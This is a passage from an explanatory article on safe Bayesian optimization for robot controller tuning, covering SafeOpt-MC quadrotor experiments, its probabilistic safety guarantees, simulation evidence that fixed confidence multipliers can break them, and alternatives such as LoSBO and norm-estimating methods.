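The team next had the quadrotor follow a point moving at 1 m/s around a circle with a one-meter radius. They limited the average tracking error to 0.2 meters and kept the rotation limit of 0.5 radians per second, now applying it to both horizontal axes. The starting controller had too large a time constant, so the quadrotor lagged behind the point and flew too small a circle. SafeOpt-MC found more aggressive parameters that let the quadrotor follow the circle almost perfectly, and every trial stayed within the limits.

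They then wanted to know how fast the vehicle could go. They treated speed as a context, because optimizing it as a third parameter would have meant exploring the safe region at every speed. A context is a condition that affects the result but that the algorithm takes as given when it chooses the controller parameters. It can also be something nobody can set directly, such as the battery level or the weather.

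The GP handles contexts by multiplying two kernels, one for the parameters and one for the context $z$:

$$k\bigl((a,i,z),(a',i',z')\bigr) = k_a\bigl((a,i),(a',i')\bigr)\; k_z(z,z')$$

The index $i$ identifies the function the value belongs to, either the performance or one of the safety measures. Because of the product, one flight provides information about another only if both their parameters and their speeds are similar. The length-scale for speed was 0.25 m/s, so data from 1 m/s help predict values at 1.2 m/s but barely affect predictions at 1.8 m/s.

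Starting from the data at 1 m/s, the team selected the highest speed for which the GP already classified at least one controller as safe. They tuned the parameters there, used the new data to find the next speed, and repeated the process until they reached 1.8 m/s. At that speed the vehicle needs more than three times as much sideways acceleration as at 1 m/s, and its actuators reached their limits. The best time constant increased because the aggressive settings that worked at low speed were no longer safe. The average error came close to its limit of 0.2 meters and would have exceeded it if the vehicle had gone any faster.

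The experimenters could raise the speed gradually because they controlled it. A battery's charge or the wind may change before the GP has enough data on the new conditions. SafeOpt-MC therefore assumes that every context it encounters has at least one controller already classified as safe. If there is none, the algorithm has to stop and request an expert's help.

The robot must also be able to measure a context. *Event-triggered safe Bayesian optimization on quadcopters*, by Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, addresses changes in the system that no sensor detects. Their algorithm compares each new score with the GP's prediction. When the two differ significantly, it returns to a safe backup controller and starts exploring again. In simulations and on real quadcopters, it achieved better control over time than existing safe optimization methods. The backup controller must remain safe after the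 change, which is a demanding requirement if the change is large.

### Beyond two parameters

All of these flights tuned two controller parameters. SafeOpt compares candidates one by one, and with 100 values for each parameter, two parameters give 10,000 candidates, while six would give a trillion. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe the method as mostly suited to problems with few parameters. They also mention the difficulty of choosing a suitable GP prior when there are many dimensions, each of which needs its own length-scale.

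In 2017, Rikky Duivenvoorden, Berkenkamp, Nicolas Carion, Krause and Schoellig published a variant that works without the grid. It uses particle swarm optimization, in which a group of candidate points moves through the parameter space and shares information about the best places found. The swarm moves within the GP model, so the search requires computing time but no flights. According to the SafeOpt documentation, one swarm looks for points that would expand the safe set and another for points that could be the maximum, with 20 particles in each by default. The approach, which the documentation describes as a heuristic, does not support contexts, so an engineer who wanted to repeat the speed experiment would need the grid version.

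Swarms reduce the computation needed to choose the next flight, but a large parameter space can still require many flights. Matteo Turchetta and coauthors addressed this in 2019 with a method that checks the safety of new parameters only when the optimizer needs them, so it does not use trials to map parts of the safe set that are unlikely to contain the optimum. *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (2021), which Krause coauthored, extends that method to controllers that keep adapting while the machine is in use.

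## Does the high-probability guarantee hold in practice?

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeOpt-MC never violates a safety constraint and, after enough trials, recommends parameters that score within $\epsilon$ of the safely reachable optimum. The engineer chooses $\delta$ and $\epsilon$. The guarantee covers a whole tuning run, so $\delta = 0.01$ means that at most one run in 100 should contain a violation.

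The proof requires a starting set of parameters that really are safe. The measurement noise must be sub-Gaussian, which means that large errors become rare at least as quickly as under a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The engineer must also know a number $B$ that is at least as large as the RKHS norm of the performance and safety functions. Finally, the confidence multiplier must be

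$$\beta_n = B + 4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma_{(n-1)(q+1)} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}$$

Here $n$ is the trial number and $q$ is the number of safety measures. Each flight measures $q+1$ functions, so there are $(n-1)(q+1)$ measurements before trial $n$. The information capacity $\gamma$ is again the most information that this many measurements could provide. The term $B$ allows for an irregularly shaped function, and the rest of the expression for misleading noise.

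Lemma 1 of the paper states that, with this multiplier, the probability is at least $1-\delta$ that every true value lies inside its confidence interval for all parameters, functions and trials at once. Only the noise is random, so this holds even if an adversary chooses the functions, as long as their norm stays below $B$.

If every interval contains the true value, any candidate whose lower bounds are all at or above zero is safe. The algorithm flies only such candidates and members of the initial safe set, so a violation can occur only if at least one interval fails to contain the true value. The probability of that is at most $\delta$.

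Theorem 1 guarantees both safety and near-optimality for a version of the algorithm that uses a known Lipschitz constant to extend the safe set. Each trial evaluates the most uncertain potential maximizer or expander, so after finitely many trials either the safe set has grown or the remaining uncertainty has fallen to $\epsilon$. Because the list of candidates is finite, the safe set can grow only finitely many times. The quadrotor experiments used the version without a Lipschitz constant, for which the paper gives a weaker result. Lemma 2 preserves the safety guarantee, but Berkenkamp and colleagues say it is difficult to prove that this version fully explores the safely reachable set.

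### Two standard deviations

Berkenkamp and colleagues used a constant multiplier of 2 in the quadrotor flights instead of the formula for $\beta_n$, which they considered potentially too conservative for experiments. They explain that a constant value roughly limits the risk of each trial, not of the whole run.

At the edge of the safe set, the lower bound equals the threshold. With a multiplier of 2, the true value there is below the threshold with probability 2.3% if the GP's uncertainty is accurate. Thirty independent trials at the edge would have about a 50% chance of at least one violation. Real runs are less risky because many trials lie well inside the safe set. A multiplier of 3, which some other groups have used, would reduce the chance for 30 edge trials to 4%, and 3.4 would reduce it to 1%.

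This calculation treats the unknown function as a random draw from the GP prior. Lemma 1 covers every function with a norm up to $B$, including the worst case, so it needs much wider intervals. In the one-parameter example with a first score of 2 and a noise level of 0.1, setting $B = 10$, $\gamma = 5$ and $\delta = 0.01$ gives a multiplier of about 11.3 and shrinks the first safe set from ±0.82 to about ±0.14. A function that reaches 2 has a norm of at least 2 under this kernel, and the formula adds a noise term to $B$, so the multiplier must be greater than 2 whatever the value of $\gamma$.

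Even 11.3 may be too low. Lemma 1 adapts a theorem by Chowdhury and Gopalan. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024), that theorem requires the GP's noise variance to be at least 1, but in the example it is 0.01. The paper gives a related formula for smaller variances. If the measurements carry the same amount of information, this formula yields about 14.4, which shrinks the safe set further, to ±0.09.

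The near-optimality guarantee is even further from what happens in practice. With a multiplier of 11.3, 1,000 reachable candidates and a tolerance of 0.1, Theorem 1 would guarantee a near-optimal result only after more than 100 million flights, whereas the quadrotor had good controller gains after 30.

### How often the shortcut fails

Fiedler and colleagues tested the fixed multiplier in simulation. They generated 100 random functions of one parameter, each with an RKHS norm of 10, and placed the threshold so that part of the range was unsafe. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. In the table below, final performance is the share of the distance from the threshold to the function's maximum that the algorithm covered.

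| Multiplier | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Computed, norm wrongly set to 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Computed, true norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Computed, norm set to 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

The paper's text emphasizes one function, on which 2,862 of 10,000 runs included a violation with the multiplier fixed at 2. The table shows that this function was the worst of the 100 and that the average violation rate was about 4%. The worst function still matters because the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function that meets the premises, and an engineer tuning one robot cannot tell whether its function is an easy one. With the norm wrongly set to 2.5, the average failure rate was within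 the 1% the researchers had allowed, but on one function 1,338 of 10,000 runs failed.

All these runs used the Lipschitz version of SafeOpt, with a Lipschitz constant computed from the true function. Fiedler and colleagues deliberately left out the quadrotor variant, whose failure rates could differ.

Schoellig's more recent position is close to the critics'. In the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), she and her coauthors accept that constants such as 2 often invalidate the guarantees, but add that such constants may still produce usefully cautious behavior. Fiedler and colleagues likewise call optimization with such a constant a form of cautious Bayesian optimization. They consider it a different problem from hard safety, where no violation is acceptable, so by their standard the quadrotor experiments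 demonstrated cautious optimization.

### A norm that engineers cannot look up

The obvious repair is to compute the multiplier, as Fiedler and colleagues do in Real-β-SafeOpt, which produced the last three rows of the table. It replaces the information capacity with a quantity computable from the parameters already tried. With the true norm, it never broke the threshold, but almost a third of its runs never got started. When the assumed norm was doubled, as a careful engineer might do, more than two-thirds of the runs failed to start.

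It also still requires $B$. For a function built from kernel-shaped bumps, $f(a) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(a, a_i)$, the norm is given by

$$\|f\|_k^2 = \sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i \alpha_j\, k(a_i, a_j)$$

If the prior standard deviation is 1, a single bump of height 2 has a norm of 2. The norm rises, and can become infinite, when a function varies faster than the kernel implies. With a squared-exponential kernel of length-scale 1, a bump of the same shape but with length-scale 0.5 has an infinite norm. An engineer who assumes too long a length-scale may therefore be unable to compensate by choosing a large $B$.

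Other kernels are less sensitive to errors in the length-scale, but those errors still matter. In a test with Matérn kernels, Fiedler and colleagues set the length-scale to four times its true value, and 12.57% of Real-β-SafeOpt's runs included a violation. The problem also occurs outside tests with random functions. Stenger and colleagues cite 2019 work in which Wischnewski and coauthors reported safety violations caused by wrong GP settings.

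Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper limit. Numerical methods generally provide lower limits, which cannot guarantee safety. Trial and error cannot be used either, because even the first trial has to be safe. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice while their safety depends on this upper limit.

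Even knowing the true norm might not help much. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that performance often changes most sharply in the unsafe region. Their example is the system $x_{k+1} = a\,x_k$, which settles when $a = 0.9999$ and diverges when $a = 1.0001$. A norm large enough to cover that jump forces the algorithm to take tiny steps even where the function is smooth. The abrupt drop in score when the quadrotor crashed was probably a jump of this kind.

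### Limiting the slope instead

Fiedler and colleagues propose to remove the norm from the safety rule altogether. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), extends the safe set using only the latest measured score $\hat J_{n-1}$, a limit $E$ on the size of the noise, and a Lipschitz constant $L$:

$$S_n = S_{n-1} \cup \{\,a : \hat J_{n-1} - E - L\,\lVert a - a_{n-1}\rVert \ge J_{\min}\,\}$$

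The true score of the last trial is at least $\hat J_{n-1} - E$, and a new candidate's true score can be lower than the last trial's by at most $L$ times the distance between them. If both bounds hold, every trial is safe with certainty, not just with high probability. The GP is still used to select which safe candidate to fly, but a bad kernel or multiplier can only slow the search. Engineers can therefore adjust these settings freely, even during a run.

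If no score in the one-parameter example is off by more than 0.3, the first score certifies every parameter value within 0.85 of the start when the Lipschitz constant is 2. Doubling the constant to 4 halves that distance.

On the 100 random functions, LoSBO never broke the threshold, failed to get started in only 0.018% of runs, and reached a final performance of 90.9%, the best of all the settings. But it is not proven to find the safely reachable optimum. It also requires bounded noise, which excludes Gaussian noise, and in these tests it was given a correct Lipschitz constant.

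Researchers disagree about whether engineers can supply that constant. Fiedler and colleagues argue that a limit on the rate of change has a clear meaning, that control engineers already work with such limits, and that physical knowledge or detailed simulations can provide them. Berkenkamp and colleagues had found a kernel easier to specify than a Lipschitz constant. Tokmak and colleagues consider the constant about as hard to estimate as the norm. Stenger and colleagues, who include two of LoSBO's developers, say finding one "is not trivial" and suggest a sensitivity analysis or a simulation.

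LoSBO has one mathematical advantage in that a limit on the norm implies a limit on the slope, but not the reverse. In the one-parameter example, a norm of at most 10 means a slope of at most 10, so anyone who could supply $B$ could also supply $L$. With $L = 10$, LoSBO's first safe set would be ±0.17, slightly wider than the ±0.14 that Lemma 1 allows.

LoSBO therefore needs less knowledge of the function but more of the noise. What it needs to know about the function is still hard to get. Data sheets don't list how fast a flight's score changes with a gain, and a simulation gives this slope only for the simulated vehicle. Small modeling errors could change the slope greatly near the limit of stability, where it matters most. Estimating it from flights is circular, as Fiedler and colleagues note, because those flights must already be safe.

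### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and his coauthors keep the norm but let the algorithm estimate it during the run. In their first version, *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), a small neural network predicts the norm from the GP's mean and from how densely the trials cover the parameter space. The algorithm then generates random functions that agree with the measurements and checks whether the prediction is at least their average norm plus a statistical margin. If the prediction is still too low after a set number of random functions, the algorithm multiplies it by a safety factor.

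The theorem for PACSBO assumes that the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the norm of the true function. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, especially when the true norm is very large and there are few measurements. Their theorem covers only the norm estimate, and they left a safety proof for the whole algorithm to future work.

The 2025 version supplies that proof. Its algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data and discards the several dozen with the largest norms. It then sets $B$ to the largest remaining norm or a neural network's estimate, whichever is higher. It also estimates separate norms for small regions around the trials, so a distant jump in the function does not make the search too cautious everywhere.

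Under the safety theorem, with confidence at least $1-\kappa$, all trials are safe with probability at least $(1-\gamma)(1-\delta)$, where $\gamma$ now denotes the allowed probability of underestimating the norm. Tokmak and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.1$ and both $\delta$ and $\kappa$ to 0.01 in their experiments. These values guarantee at least an 89% chance of a run without violations, with 99% confidence, which is much lower than the 99% chance in the examples above. In a test on 200 synthetic functions, the algorithm underestimated the norm only twice, a rate of 1% compared with the allowed 10%.

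They also compared their algorithm with SafeOpt on six simulated control tasks with one to eight parameters. SafeOpt with a small assumed norm often broke the threshold, for instance by crashing a lunar lander. A large assumed norm mostly made SafeOpt explore too little or stop early. The new algorithm stayed safe and improved performance on all six tasks.

Its theorem assumes that the norm of the true function behaves like one more draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues concede that this imposes a prior on the unknown function and essentially puts them in a Bayesian setting. An engineer who accepts a prior could instead trust the GP's own prior, under which 3.4 standard deviations were enough for 30 trials at the edge. The advantage of estimating the norm is that surprising scores can widen the intervals, which they cannot do in an ordinary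 GP with fixed settings.

### Noise that depends on the controller

The assumption about noise can also fail. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, argue that noise often depends on the parameters and that some sensors produce large errors more often than sub-Gaussian noise allows. Their algorithm draws many samples from a model of the noise and uses the largest as its limit. It therefore needs a noise model it can sample from, and it still needs the RKHS norm.

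In a synthetic test with heavy-tailed noise that grew with the parameter, SafeOpt with standard intervals violated the threshold and the new algorithm did not. However, the standard intervals assumed a noise level of 0.00001, and the actual noise at a parameter value of 0.5 was about 10,000 times larger. The violations could therefore be due to the wrong noise level rather than the heavy tails. The new algorithm also tuned a controller for a Franka robot arm over 200 trials without a violation, but only in simulation.

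### Tests on real machines

The hardware tests that report violation counts are small. Both versions of the norm-estimating algorithm tuned two controller gains on a Furuta pendulum, in which a rotating arm keeps a hinged rod balanced upright. PACSBO had no failures in 15 trials, and its successor had none in 30. Stenger and colleagues list uses of SafeOpt-type methods on rotational drives and legged robots, so the approach works on more than one kind of machine.

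Like the first quadrotor experiment, each pendulum experiment was a single tuning run, so these results cannot confirm a guarantee that each run has a 99% chance of avoiding violations. Researchers would need about 300 runs without a violation, or 9,000 trials at 30 per run, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs include one. Failure rates for these algorithms therefore come from simulations, where the researchers know the true function and a violation does no damage.
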